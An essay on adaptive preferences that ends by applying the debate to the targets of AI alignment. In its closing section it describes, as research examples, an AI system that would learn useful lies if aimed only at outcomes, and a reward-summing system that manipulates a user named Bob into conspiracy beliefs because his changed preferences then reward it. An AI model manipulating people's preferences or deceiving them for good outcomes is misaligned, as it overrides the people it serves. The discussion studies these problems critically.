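One reason to discount adapted wants is that the person did not form them autonomously. On Elster's and Colburn's accounts, the cause of an adapted want is hidden from the person, so she has not decided for herself what to want. Begon gives the example of a woman who gave up her dream of becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher had subtly undermined her. She rejects the teacher's view of women, so once she sees his influence, she must find another reason for her choice or reconsider it.

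Nussbaum and Khader appeal instead to flourishing. If Jayamma's acceptance of her wages helps to keep her poor, then serving her cannot mean satisfying it. Nussbaum judges a want by whether its content fits her list, while Khader also looks at its history. Khader accepts an oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango because it is harmless, and a comfortable person's wish to risk death in extreme sports because deprivation did not produce it.

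The remaining ground is bias towards the status quo. Suppose that 60 in 100 young people in a town want to attend a college while it is open, but only 30 want to after it has been closed for years. A council that follows the majority will keep the college open if it is open and closed if it is closed. Either way, the council can say it gave people what they wanted, even though the decision helped produce those wants. Nussbaum objects to treating all existing preferences as equal because this leaves no basis for a radical criticism of unjust institutions.

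### Whether the deprived prefer what they have

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, attacks the first premise. She thinks that Jayamma and the others mostly do not have the wants that philosophers attribute to them. Baber ranks Jayamma's options like this, from best to worst:

1. A better job, without frustration.
2. Her present job, without frustration.
3. Her present job, with frustration.

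No better job is available, so Jayamma takes the second option. She has judged her prospects by what happens to women like her, and sees no point in longing for something she will not get. She would gladly take a better job if someone offered one.

Vasanti's years in an abusive marriage fit the same pattern. She preferred a home without beatings to one with occasional beatings, and either to living on the street. She believed, reasonably but wrongly, that leaving her husband would make her homeless. She left when her own family, contrary to custom, took her in. Her beliefs about her options had constrained her choice.

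Baber's account depends on distinguishing desire from preference. She thinks Nussbaum and Elster understand desire as something a person feels, such as a craving. Preference is a disposition. Someone prefers X to Y if she would choose X after proper deliberation and with all the relevant information. The fox stopped craving the grapes, but he would still have jumped for them if they had come within reach, so he preferred them all along. Baber compares him to a dieter who no longer craves bread and cheese but would happily eat them if they were not fattening.

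Part of this disagreement is about what "preference" means. Anyone who defines it as informed choice will find fewer changed preferences than someone who defines it by what people feel or say. But Baber also makes a testable prediction that deprived people will take better options once they believe these are real. She contrasts them with the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. Some became attached to their captors, rejected the government's help and defended the robbers after being freed. They did not eagerly take the chance to escape, so their preferences probably had changed. Baber thinks such cases are rare.

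Baber's evidence that wants adjusted to scarcity are rare comes from a handful of stories that other people collected for other purposes. The women of Andhra Pradesh demanded clean water only after a programme that may have changed their outlook as well as informed them. Survey results are just as ambiguous. Between 2003 and 2013, the share of Nigerian women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 to 21 percent. Baber suspects that many of the women who agreed were reporting the local rules, and that learning about other ways of life taught them to tell those rules from their own views. But it is equally possible that their values changed. To find out, researchers would need to have asked the same women what they wanted for themselves before and after they learned about other ways of life.

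Baber's account also covers people who have acquired a taste for poor conditions. On her view, preferences show which options are better for a person, though the better option may still be bad. Denying a woman the option she prefers because of how the preference arose makes her worse off by her own standards and gives her no new options. But she would be better off still with something she ranks higher, so there is good reason to widen her options. Baber therefore reaches much the same policy as Nussbaum without discounting anyone's preferences.

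That works well for Jayamma. It helps less with the student, who we assume would turn down the elite college today. Baber would ask whether she would still turn it down with full information. If she would, Baber's theory gives no reason to discount her want.

### Endorsement on reflection

Bruckner (2011) challenges the autonomy ground in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, arguing that Colburn never establishes that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. He proposes judging an adaptive preference by whether the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she has never reflected on it. If she would, then on his account the preference is rational and worth pursuing, whatever produced it.

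Suppose the adviser tells the student that she lost interest in the elite college because it seemed out of reach. She might reply that this is probably true, but she has found a subject she loves and would not want her old ambition back. Her want then counts in full under Bruckner's test, but it would not if the explanation left her unable to say anything in its favor.

The test leaves the judgement to the student, but its results depend on what counts as reflection. Bruckner accepts that some kinds of reflection are too weak, since a person can reflect on inconsistent preferences and still endorse them. Requiring full knowledge of every alternative would be far too demanding.

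A harder problem is that the barrier may have shaped the standards she uses to judge her preference. Begon imagines the sexist teacher succeeding completely. When the woman learns why she gave up science, she says that he did the right thing, because science is not for women. She endorses her preference, and it fits everything else she believes. A defender of the endorsement test can either accept that her preference counts or add conditions on the circumstances in which she reflects. Terlazzo adds the condition that the person must have valuable alternatives that she can see herself taking, so her endorsement alone no longer decides whether the preference counts.

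### Dorsey's dilemma

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, claims that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic.

This challenge sets two tests for any proposed ground for objecting to adapted wants. The ground should pick out the troubling wants and spare the harmless ones. The objection should also depend on the adaptation itself, so that a want with the same content and effects but a different history would escape it. It is hard to pass both tests, because an objection to all adaptation also applies to everyone who outgrew a childhood ambition, and a further condition added to spare them may turn out to explain the whole objection without any help from adaptation.

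The appeal to autonomy does badly on both tests. Many hidden influences produce harmless tastes, while Sen's beggars often know exactly what they are suppressing and why. A clever advertisement can also make someone want a thing that is freely available, so if hidden causes discredit wants, they discredit some that were never adjusted to scarcity.

Nussbaum's version of the flourishing ground passes the first test if her list is right, but it fails the second, because dirty water harms a person who has always been content with it as much as one who learned to be. Khader comes closer, since she requires both a harmful want and a history of deprivation. But the mountaineer and the deprived woman may be in equal danger, so harm alone does not explain why Khader treats them differently. The difference is that the deprived woman's want would probably disappear under better conditions. Khader's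 distinction therefore depends on what the woman would want under those conditions, which raises the problem of which imagined conditions matter.

The objection from status quo bias passes the second test, because the bias arises from adaptation. It does less well on the first, because a harmless want that adjusted to what was available biases the council's count as much as a harmful one. It is also an objection to a way of making collective decisions. If closing the college cut its support from 60 votes in 100 to 30, the council may have good reason not to treat the lower number as justifying the closure. But someone who lost interest in the college because it closed is not necessarily wrong about her own life.

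### A fault in reasoning

In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (*Utilitas*, 2021), Eftekhari argues against Dorsey that the fault lies in how the person reasons. On this account, some adaptive preferences are irrational on their face because the person has changed what her reasons mean in order to support the new preference.

Suppose a car buyer cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior because she has a long commute. Then the efficient car becomes unavailable. She can sensibly buy the elegant one, because availability is a proper consideration when she decides what to do overall. But if she now decides that fuel efficiency never mattered much, she has made a mistake, because the commute that made her care about it is as long as before. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* also treats altered standards as a mistake, since an option's unavailability gives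 no reason to change one's view of its qualities or of what makes such a thing good.

This ground does better on both of Dorsey's tests than the others. It doesn't discount the wants of the buyer who knowingly settles for the elegant car, or of the student who deliberately turns her attention to what the local college offers, but it does discount the fox's. The option's unavailability also causes the error, so adaptation seems to be a real part of the explanation. Dorsey could still reply that the general fault is changing one's standards for an irrelevant reason. The buyer would make the same mistake if she stopped caring about fuel because a salesman had flattered her.

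Even if the reply succeeds, it may not support the original argument. Costella, in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, warns against confusing whether an adaptive preference is rational with whether it contributes to well-being. Bad reasoning may lead a student to a preference that suits her very well. Baber even suggests that self-deception may serve people better than deliberate effort, because it avoids the same frustration with less work. The diagnosis also does not apply to Jayamma if Baber is right that she reasoned correctly.

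The second premise is therefore too strong. A want does not stop counting just because it formed when an option was closed, and attempts to say when such a want should not count mostly rely on something other than the closed option. The weaker claim that adaptation can make a want poor evidence about the closed option still holds.

Suppose the elite college would suit half of the students like her. While it is open, 20 percent of the students it would suit and 90 percent of the others rank the local college first. An adviser who sees that ranking can infer that the chance the elite college would suit the student is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18 percent. After the elite college has been closed for years, those shares rise to 80 and 95 percent. The same ranking then implies a chance of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.95), or 46 percent, which is close to the original 50 percent because most students in both groups now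 rank the local college first.

This version is not insulting to the student and does not treat her want as defective, and her ranking of the options she has had remains as informative as ever. It assumes that something can suit her whether or not she wants it now. A philosopher who thinks that her good is just the satisfaction of her present wants will deny that it is something separate that those wants could be evidence of.

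### Disability and the testimony of contentment

Most readers of Sen and Nussbaum agree that the people they describe are deprived. Disability is a harder case because many disabled people deny that their condition makes their lives worse. A growing body of evidence shows that disabled people rate their own welfare as high as other people rate theirs, and sometimes higher. Researchers call this the disability paradox because it surprises the many non-disabled people who regard becoming disabled as one of the worst things that could happen to them. Some disabled people also refuse cures or defend the right to have disabled children.

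Disabled people know what their lives are like, which is a strong reason to believe them, but on the argument from origins their experience is also a reason to doubt them, because they may have adapted to their circumstances. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks this reasoning is dangerous because it lets non-disabled people keep their prejudices by dismissing anyone in a position to correct them. She also objects that if a list of basic goods includes physical health and bodily integrity, a disabled life automatically scores lower. No disabled person's satisfaction could then count as evidence against the list, even though whether the list is right is part of the dispute. Begon doubts that Nussbaum's approach has to treat disability so negatively but shares the worry about excluding people who disagree with the list.

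Barnes would discount a preference only if it clashes with the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. An example is a woman who says she wants to stay with a violent husband but lives in fear of him. Begon replies that the test misses people who have absorbed everyday sexism without distress. It may also cast doubt on sound preferences, since people can be stressed or frightened by lives that on the whole they prefer.

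Begon's own answer depends on how the listener plans to use the testimony. A preference can be a poor guide to a person's well-being, to what society owes them, or to both. Begon's examples, some of which involve disability, divide as follows.

| Preference or choice | Good guide to her well-being? | Good guide to what society owes her? |
|---|---|---|
| A deaf person prefers a life without music, for hidden reasons she would reject | No | Not a matter of justice if she has other aesthetic experiences |
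| A deaf person prefers not to take part in politics, for hidden reasons she would reject | No | No |
| A disabled person avoids a university that treats disabled people badly, but would like an accessible one | Yes, as things are | Her choice is not; her wish for an accessible university is |
| A disabled person facing biased employers deliberately puts hobbies and relationships before work | Possibly, as things are | No |
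| A disabled person has come to believe that education is not for people like her, and everything else she thinks agrees | Yes, given her present outlook | No |

The question of what society owes people needs separate treatment because when one person's wants adapt, others can be affected. In Ronald Dworkin's theory of justice, for example, the state should help with the disadvantages that people would have insured against. If people stopped seeing mental illness as worth insuring against, the state would stop taxing to help people who have it.

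So when a public body decides what everyone is entitled to, or whether someone gave up an opportunity voluntarily, Begon allows it to discount some people's statements that they are content. She doesn't think this permits it to overrule them. If only a person's choices have adapted, the public body should provide the missing option and ask them what it should look like. If the person has come to value the opportunity less, it may also need to discuss with them why the option could be worth having. Begon expects hidden influences to shape some of almost everyone's preferences, so finding one in a disabled person doesn't show that they reason worse than other people.

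Begon's approach also reduces conflicts by describing entitlements in general terms. A wheelchair user who sees no great value in walking does not dispute the value of mobility, and a deaf person can do without music and still value art. Begon would not let people who have never had an opportunity such as work or education veto it as an entitlement for everyone. But someone has to decide which descriptions are general enough, and a non-disabled official may well think that walking should be an entitlement.

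### Whether patients or the public should value illness

Health economists had to settle this question because they needed numbers to compare treatments. They use quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and a year of illness usually counts as less. One way to value a year with an illness is to ask how much life a person would give up to be rid of it. If ten years with the illness seem as good to her as six in full health, each year with it counts as 0.6. Her answer can depend on whether she has the illness.

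In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance reported that members of the public rated life on dialysis at about 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at about 0.56. In 1990, Boyd and colleagues found a similar pattern for a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. Patients with a colostomy rated life with it at about 0.92, compared with 0.80 among people without one. These differences are larger than the average. Pooling many comparisons, Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference in 2006, while in 2010 Peeters and Stiggelbout found somewhat higher ratings among patients when the question was about trading away years of life.

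The dialysis figures show why it matters whose value is used. With the public's value, keeping a patient alive on dialysis for ten more years is worth 3.9 quality-adjusted years, and giving that patient ten years of full health instead is worth another 6.1. With the patients' value, the figures are 5.6 and 4.4. Patients' contentment raises the value of keeping them alive but lowers the value of curing them, so neither set of numbers favours patients in every decision.

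Supporters of patients' values argue that patients know what the illness is like. People imagining it tend to think of the shock of falling ill and overlook how well they would cope later. Supporters of the public's values reply that the public pays for the health service and anyone might need it. They also worry, in line with Sen's objection, that a patient who has forgotten what full health was like, or lowered her expectations, will understate what she has lost.

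People who have lived both with and without a condition still don't judge it from a neutral point of view, because they always look back from one of the two states. In 2006, Smith and colleagues found that people whose colostomies had been reversed valued life with a colostomy less than people who still had one did. Perhaps those whose colostomies had been reversed could see clearly what they had lost once they had it back. They may also have misremembered, or adapted again, this time to good health.

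Public bodies differ on whose values to use. The agency that advises England's health service on treatments normally has patients describe their own health, then scores those descriptions using values from the general public. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency has preferred values from people who have the condition. The English approach is close to Begon's division of labour, in which patients are the authority on how they are and the public on what its money should buy. But the public sets the values mostly by imagining illnesses it has never had, and the evidence on dialysis and colostomies suggests that people can imagine illnesses to be worse than patients find them.

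## Counterfactual wants: which imagined conditions matter

When adaptation has made the student's present want poor evidence about the elite college, her adviser can ask what she would want if her conditions were better. This is a counterfactual want. The proposal is to give it some weight when deciding what to do for her. An adviser who followed it exactly would score each option x as

score(x) = (1 − w) · U(x, now) + w · U(x, better)

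where U(x, now) is what the option is worth to her today, U(x, better) is what it would be worth to her under the better conditions, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the elite college is worth 0 to her now and 2 under better conditions, and the local college is worth 1 either way. The elite college scores 2w and the local one 1, so the adviser recommends the elite college if w is above a half.

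That threshold depends on how the adviser compares the two sets of utilities, because preferences do not fix the scale of either set. If the adviser doubles all the imagined student's utilities, the elite college scores 4w and the local one 1 + w, and the threshold falls to 1/3. The adviser must also decide which conditions count as better, and that choice can matter even more.

### Four versions of the question

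An adviser could imagine at least four kinds of improvement:

- **More options now.** What would she choose if someone widened her choice set today and changed nothing else?
- **More options throughout her upbringing.** What would she want if she had grown up with a wider choice set?
- **Full information and clear thought.** What would she want if she knew what each option was like and made no errors of reasoning?
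- **Her wants before they adjusted.** What did she want before the barrier changed her mind, and what would she want now if that had lasted?

Suppose the student wanted to go to the elite college at 14. At 16 she decided she couldn't go there and lost interest. She is now 18 and hopes to become a physiotherapist. The four questions could then each have a different answer.

| Version | Her answer | Reason |
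|---|---|---|
| More options now | The local college | She no longer wants the elite one, so she declines a free place |
| More options throughout her upbringing | A music conservatory | With lessons her family could not afford, she would have become a serious cellist |
| Full information and clear thought | The state university | It teaches physiotherapy much better than she thinks |
| Her wants before they adjusted | The elite college | She wanted it at 14 |

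An adviser who talks about what she would "really" want has to choose one of these questions. Offering her more options now is the easiest to test, but it doesn't undo the adaptation that was the reason for looking beyond her present want. Her earlier wants may be on record, but some abandoned wants are not worth restoring, such as a child's wish to fly like a bird (Nussbaum's example). To estimate what she would want if she had grown up with more, the adviser can only compare her with other people who did.

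### Why information has a special claim

Philosophers have worked out the third version in the most detail. Full-information accounts of well-being hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she fully understood her options. On most of these accounts, what counts is what her informed self would want for her, rather than for itself. In a post on the discussion site LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author explain why with the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and so wouldn't want to look it up.

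David Enoch objects to subjectivists, who think things are good for a person because she wants them, appealing to counterfactual wants. We check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the reading determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to check. Likewise, if wanting something makes it good, it is unclear why the want should be corrected.

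Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that people can be right or wrong about what an option would be like. A woman may be desperate to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she has imagined, and the real one would make her unhappy. On Sobel's view, a want formed with an accurate picture of its object is more truly a want for that object, so a subjectivist has good reason to prefer it.

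Sobel's defence supports correcting the student's mistake about the state university, but it gives much less support to imagining her with a different childhood. Years of cello lessons would have taught her something about music, but they would also have made her someone who cares about it. The defence also doesn't support favouring her wants at 14, when she knew less than she does now. Anyone who gives weight to either of those versions of her needs another reason, such as that the barrier was unjust or that she never had a proper chance to make up her own mind.

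### Respect and valuable alternatives

Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, develops the second of those reasons from an account of respect. *Primary recognition respect* means letting a person live by her own convictions. *Secondary recognition respect* means treating her as an authority on her own good.

A government that follows Nussbaum shows people primary recognition respect, because it offers them education and health care without forcing them to use either. But if it also declares that these things make a life fully human, it implies that a woman who has thought carefully and disagrees does not understand her own good. Terlazzo contrasts this with the American Constitution's rule that each state has two senators, which people can live under without anyone declaring their values false.

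In Terlazzo's strongest example, two women believe it is wrong for women to attend school. One went to school and the other had no school to go to. If a preference is adaptive whenever it conflicts with Nussbaum's list and arose from deprivation, the woman who went to school keeps her authority over her own good. The other loses hers and can regain it only by changing her mind, no matter how long she reflects or how many schools open nearby. Her opinion then counts for less because of a deprivation she has already suffered.

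Terlazzo instead suggests that the troubling preferences are ones people would be very unlikely to want if they reflected on them in better circumstances. The fault lies in their actual circumstances, which gave them too little room to work out what they wanted. A list like Nussbaum's is still a useful guide to what people usually need to do that. Once someone has that room, thinks it over and keeps her preference, others should stop calling it adaptive. The student's adviser would therefore predict what she would want after reflecting in better circumstances, use that prediction to decide which options to open up, and then accept her answer.

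Terlazzo later added to the endorsement test the condition that a person must actually have kept the preference after reflecting on it while valuable alternatives were open to her. Khader's condition is easier to meet. Khader also accepts a preference that the person *would* keep if she had valuable alternatives, and does not require her to reflect on them. Suppose a woman never had a school to go to, but would still not want an education after years with good schools open to her. Khader would accept the preference as the woman's own, but Terlazzo would not accept it yet.

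Terlazzo's condition makes a person's standing depend partly on luck, since this woman may be as sure of her view as anyone who has had the choice. That matters less if the only consequence is that someone owes her a school. The requirement that the alternatives be valuable is harder to justify. If a depressed man seriously considers three ways of life that outsiders think worthless and chooses one, it is not obvious why their opinion should make the choice less his. But without this requirement, a woman who carefully chooses between two violent husbands has chosen autonomously, and her choice gives nobody a reason to offer her anything better.

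Khader's condition is problematic because it relies on a choice nobody has made. A government that does not want to build a school could claim that the local women would not want to attend it. Even if that is true, the women have not had the chance to decide. Since harm alone cannot distinguish the deprived woman from the mountaineer, Khader's exemption makes most sense if a person's own choice matters apart from her flourishing. If it does, there is a strong reason to let her choose while she still can, and to rely on what she would have chosen only when it is too late.

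### Whether there is an answer to find

All these proposals assume there is a fact about what the person would want. Carlsmith (2021) questions this in *On the limits of idealized values*. He considers the view that what is valuable for someone depends on what an improved version of her would value, and argues that there may be many improved versions who disagree with one another.

The values a person would hold under imagined conditions can depend on the order of their experiences. A man who falls in love with a reader of Stoic philosophy may end up with values he would not have formed if he had met someone else first. People also disagree about what counts as an improvement. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may regard it as brainwashing, but once she has read it, she will think it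 opened her eyes. Requiring full information means that her improved self must read the novel, but does not show which judgement is correct.

Letting a person decide for herself which kinds of reflection to trust may not settle the question, because she may be undecided or trust a method she would reject if she knew more. Asking which method her improved self would trust is circular, because defining that improved self already requires choosing a method. Bad methods could also pass this test, since someone who has been brainwashed may well approve of the process.

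This problem is acute for the student's upbringing, because she could have had more options in countless ways. Suppose we could replay her childhood 100 times, each time giving her more options in a different way. She might end up wanting the elite college in 50 replays, the conservatory in 30 and the local college in 20, so there would be no single thing she would have wanted.

The best reply is that this is often good enough. Carlsmith notes that improved versions of a person may largely agree, and that we use vague concepts constantly. Some people are definitely bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. A reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong summary of objections to full-information accounts, argues similarly. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable, and that implication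 doesn't count against a theory.

This reply is most convincing when the options differ greatly. If the student wanted some further education in 97 of the 100 replays but now wanted none, her adviser would have good reason to worry. The replays would help much less in choosing between the elite college and the conservatory. Experiments such as the Michigan mailing can establish such facts about groups if the imagined change is small and specific, but no experiment has rerun the same students' childhoods.

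### Whether the imagined person can speak for the actual one

Even if there is a clear answer, the person who gives it may be so unlike the student that it is hard to see why her opinion should count. Connie Rosati raised this objection to full-information accounts, which she describes as relying on an Ideal Advisor, the person's own fully informed self.

In a review, Norlin (1995) illustrates Rosati's argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this hurts them, the imagined self who advises her must be able to feel what they feel. But the woman herself may lack that ability, and then she has no more reason to care what this advisor wants than a person who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it.

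Rosati also doubts that such an advisor could exist. Comparing two flavours of ice cream is easy because tasting one does not change the taster. Comparing a life of sympathy with a life of insensitivity is harder because appreciating each from the inside takes a different kind of person. An advisor who could become both kinds of person might have no stable character from which to prefer one life. Norlin thinks this shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

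Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach was unworkable. For example, to compare all the first kisses she might have had, an advisor would need to experience each of them as someone who had never been kissed, which she can do only once. Even if she could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, remembering an innocent life after living a thousand others is not much like living it. According to crazy88's post, Sobel added that the process might drive her mad, or might make ordinary human life seem so limited by comparison that she would think her actual self better off dead.

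By 2009, Sobel regarded informed-desire accounts as the most plausible available, although he did not think he had answered every objection to them. He pointed out that people do not feel alienated from a good merely because they have yet to discover that they like it. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse the advice because it might give them new desires. This answer is convincing when a person lacks only information, but less so when the experience would change her tastes, which was Rosati's point.

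Others defend a less demanding account. Norlin suggests that the adviser could know everything the person is *capable* of knowing, rather than everything there is to know, and thinks Rosati might accept this. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self could reasonably want a person to want only what that person could rationally come to want, and that this depends on what the informed self could reliably convey to her. On either approach, the student remains recognisably herself. Her adviser could arrange for her to spend a week at each college and talk to students from similar families. The advice would be less complete, but she could understand it and judge it for herself.

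### When a choice changes what is good for her

A transformative experience, such as going to college can be, changes what a person cares about, so she cannot fully foresee how she will value her life afterwards. Suppose that by the student's values at 18, a life that begins at the elite college is worth 8 and one that begins at the local college is worth 6. She goes to the local college, makes close friends and builds her plans around the town. By her values at 22, staying is worth 7 and leaving for the kind of life the elite college would have led to is worth 5.

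Her wish to stay is now a good guide to what would benefit her, even if it began as an adaptation. At 18, however, she would have done better to take the other path. Terlazzo argues that adaptive preferences can work this way under all the most widely defended theories of well-being. If so, the weight a counterfactual want deserves can change over time. An adviser who gave it the same weight at 22 as at 18 might try to get the student to leave a life that had become the best one for her.

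The proposal can still work if it specifies a time. While the choice is still open, her adviser can give weight to what she would want with better options. Once she has built a life around the result, her present wants should usually count for more. People can still object to the barrier, however long it has lasted, because she may have been wronged at 18 even if she is content at 22, and the college still has good reason to remove it for later students.

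Specifying a time does not settle what the student should do at 18. Strohmaier and Messerli ask which preferences a person should consult when choosing a course of study that may change the career they prefer. If the student would be equally glad of whichever college she attended, elite or local, she cannot use her later approval to choose between them. She has to rely on what she cares about now, or on evidence about which life would go better by the standards she would acquire from living it.

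### Whether anyone's wants would be safe

Almost everyone wants something they would not want under conditions that somebody considers better. A critic could tell a nun that she would have wanted a career if she had grown up in a secular family, or a banker that he would have preferred teaching in a society that valued money less. If such claims justify overruling people, almost anyone could be overruled, and those with the least power are most at risk because their conditions are the easiest to criticise.

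Replacing a person's wants with reasonable ones does not remove the danger. Economists who measure a person's freedom by the available options, weighted by that person's preferences, face a similar problem, because a prisoner does not become freer by learning to like his cell. Some have proposed using the preferences it would be reasonable for the person to have instead. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* warns that this raises its own conceptual, epistemic and empirical difficulties, since people disagree about what is reasonable.

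Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, accepts that outsiders can mistake a different view of the good life, or a sensible response to bad conditions, for an adaptive preference. Her safeguards are to look for structural barriers, to recognise that judging across cultures is hard, and to assume that people generally want to flourish. These would protect the nun from this mistake if she had other good options and nothing appeared to have kept her from them. They would still allow questions about a woman who refuses medical treatment where no clinic accepts women.

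The best protection against wrong predictions is to limit what a counterfactual want can justify. If the adviser wrongly predicts that the student would want the elite college, offering her a place does little harm because she can decline it. Enrolling her against her will, or closing the local college to make her reconsider, could waste years of her life. A prediction good enough to justify adding an option may therefore be far too weak to justify removing one. Persuasion falls in between, because challenging a value someone has built her life around can cause real distress even if she remains free to keep it.

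### One place and a hundred wants

Now suppose the adviser has 100 students, each of whom would want the single top place at a college if they had no rivals. The adviser can be right about what every student would want, but at most one can get the place. The adviser imagined each student without the other 99, but the college has to choose among all 100.

Some wants, such as wanting to win a race, also make no sense without rivals. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term *positional goods* for things that are scarce for social reasons or that lose value as more people use them, such as leading jobs and quiet places in the country. Hirsch thought education was partly a positional good, because as more people earn a qualification, employers ask for a higher one, and everybody has to study longer for the same jobs.

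Positional value makes it unclear which conditions the adviser should imagine. Suppose a student values the local college at 1 and the elite college at 2, with 0.8 of that coming from its teaching and 1.2 from how few people have its degree. She prefers the elite college if only she is guaranteed a place, but if everyone is, the degree no longer sets her apart, the elite college is worth only 0.8 to her, and she prefers the local one. A survey that asks which college she would choose if every college were certain to admit her should therefore specify whether everyone else would also be admitted.

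An adviser might look for another want behind the positional one. Someone who wants to be top of the class may really want to master the subject or have a secure income, and many people can have those things at once. But some people do want to beat others, and imagining a world without rivals cannot show what would satisfy them.

### Unjust barriers and scarcity

Removing an unjust barrier is different from imagining scarcity away. Suppose 100 equally qualified students want a college's only place, but the college considers only the 80 whose families have money and chooses among them by lottery. Each of the 80 has a 1 in 80 chance, and the other 20 have none. If the college drops the barrier, all 100 have a 1 in 100 chance. Ninety-nine students still miss out, but the college now considers the 20 it had excluded, so they have a reason to find out whether they want to go.

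A useful test of an imagined improvement is whether everyone could have it at the same time. All 100 students could have accurate information, help with fees and fair consideration, but they could not all have the place. What a student would want if everyone had these improvements can therefore support her claim to them, but what she would want in a world without rivals gives her no claim to the place.

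However, some scarcity is avoidable. The college may be able to teach 200 students but admit only one because exclusivity is good for its reputation. It is then fair to ask whether the college should expand, and the students' counterfactual wants are relevant to the answer. But insofar as they want the degree because it is rare, expansion will give them less than they hoped for.

In dating, a person's options are limited by other people's willingness. Suppose a man would want to marry Alice if she were willing, but she is not. Her refusal is not a barrier for anyone to remove. Imagining that she would accept him means imagining that she has different preferences, and his counterfactual want gives him no claim on her actual ones. An employer who refuses to consider disabled applicants, by contrast, may be acting unjustly, and the law can require the employer to consider them.

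The adviser should therefore imagine that money, ignorance and prejudice no longer stand in the student's way, but that she still has to compete with other applicants. She would like the elite college best, but someone else may get the place, so the adviser also needs to know how she would rank the other colleges.

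## What an AI system should do with distorted choices

A human adviser can weigh these questions one student at a time, but an AI adviser may serve millions, so its developers have to decide in advance what it should aim for. Alignment researchers call this aim the system's target, and it determines what the system does when a student's choices are a poor guide to what she wants.

### Four targets and one student

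Suppose the student asks an AI system to help her apply to the local college. She once wanted to attend the elite one but lost interest because she thought she could never afford it. In fact, it would cost her less than the local college.

If the target is her revealed preference, the system improves her application and suggests similar colleges. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons to doubt this target. People choose things that harm them out of ignorance, addiction or impatience. They also have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious. And preferences adapt to people's circumstances, as Sen had argued, so a system guided by them could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

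If the system aims at her informed preference, it does what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, so it tells her what the elite college costs. This corrects her false belief, but her old interest may not return once she knows the price. Gabriel adds that a rational, well-informed person can still want something harmful or unethical. Developers could also imagine what she would want under several conditions other than full information.

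With an objective target, the system does not have to ask what the student would want. Gabriel considers well-being, including health, education and relationships, and notes that people disagree less about these than about which goals are rational. But both colleges provide education, so this list is too general to settle which one is better for her. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would judge a system by how much it adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, partly because AI can become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped to create or narrow. By that standard, opening the elite college to the student could count in the system's favour even if she declined to attend. Ruan deliberately gives no formula, so a public body would still have to decide which capabilities matter and how much.

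In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a narrower minimum standard for every system. It should be competent and pursue competence only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. They regard many harmful preferences as sensible adaptations to bad institutions. In one survey, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job through personal connections was common. A system that helped everyone use connections would serve their preferences but strengthen the arrangement that makes connections necessary.

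Under the floor, the system must tell the student the true price and must not say that the local college is full, even if that lie would get her to a college she would love. Kazeev and Phan make honesty a limit rather than one goal among several, because a system that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies.

Critics could say that the floor just reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan reply that developers can check each part against something other than popular opinion, such as facts for accuracy and results for competence. This works well for facts like the price of a college. It works less well for competence, because someone has to decide whether good advice should raise the student's income or keep her near her family. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's own goal determines what counts as competent advice, but the student's goal may itself have adapted to her limited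 options.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against aligning an AI system with preferences, even when it serves only one person, because preferences change, conflict from one context to another, and rest on reasons that a ranking leaves out. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. A general assistant should instead follow standards suited to its role, and the people it affects would negotiate those standards. A standard for college advisers might require them to mention affordable colleges that a student has not considered, without pressing her to apply. This would protect the student whether or not her preferences had adapted to limited options.

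Kazeev and Phan object that people with harmful values may negotiate harmful standards. Adaptation creates a similar problem because families who have never had access to a selective college may not think to ask for a rule about mentioning one. Someone therefore needs to raise the options that others have stopped considering.

### Wants that the system can change

An adviser also affects what the student comes to want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modelled this by extending the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts step by step and collects rewards. In the ordinary version, the system's act affects the state of the world, s, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add θ (theta), the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions.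 The system's act a now affects both:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same act can be good according to what a person wants today and bad according to what she will want next year. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to everything she could come to want. Someone then has to decide whether her present judgement or a later one counts.

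In the main example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He values each showing at −100 before the change and at 100 afterwards. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so it converts him.

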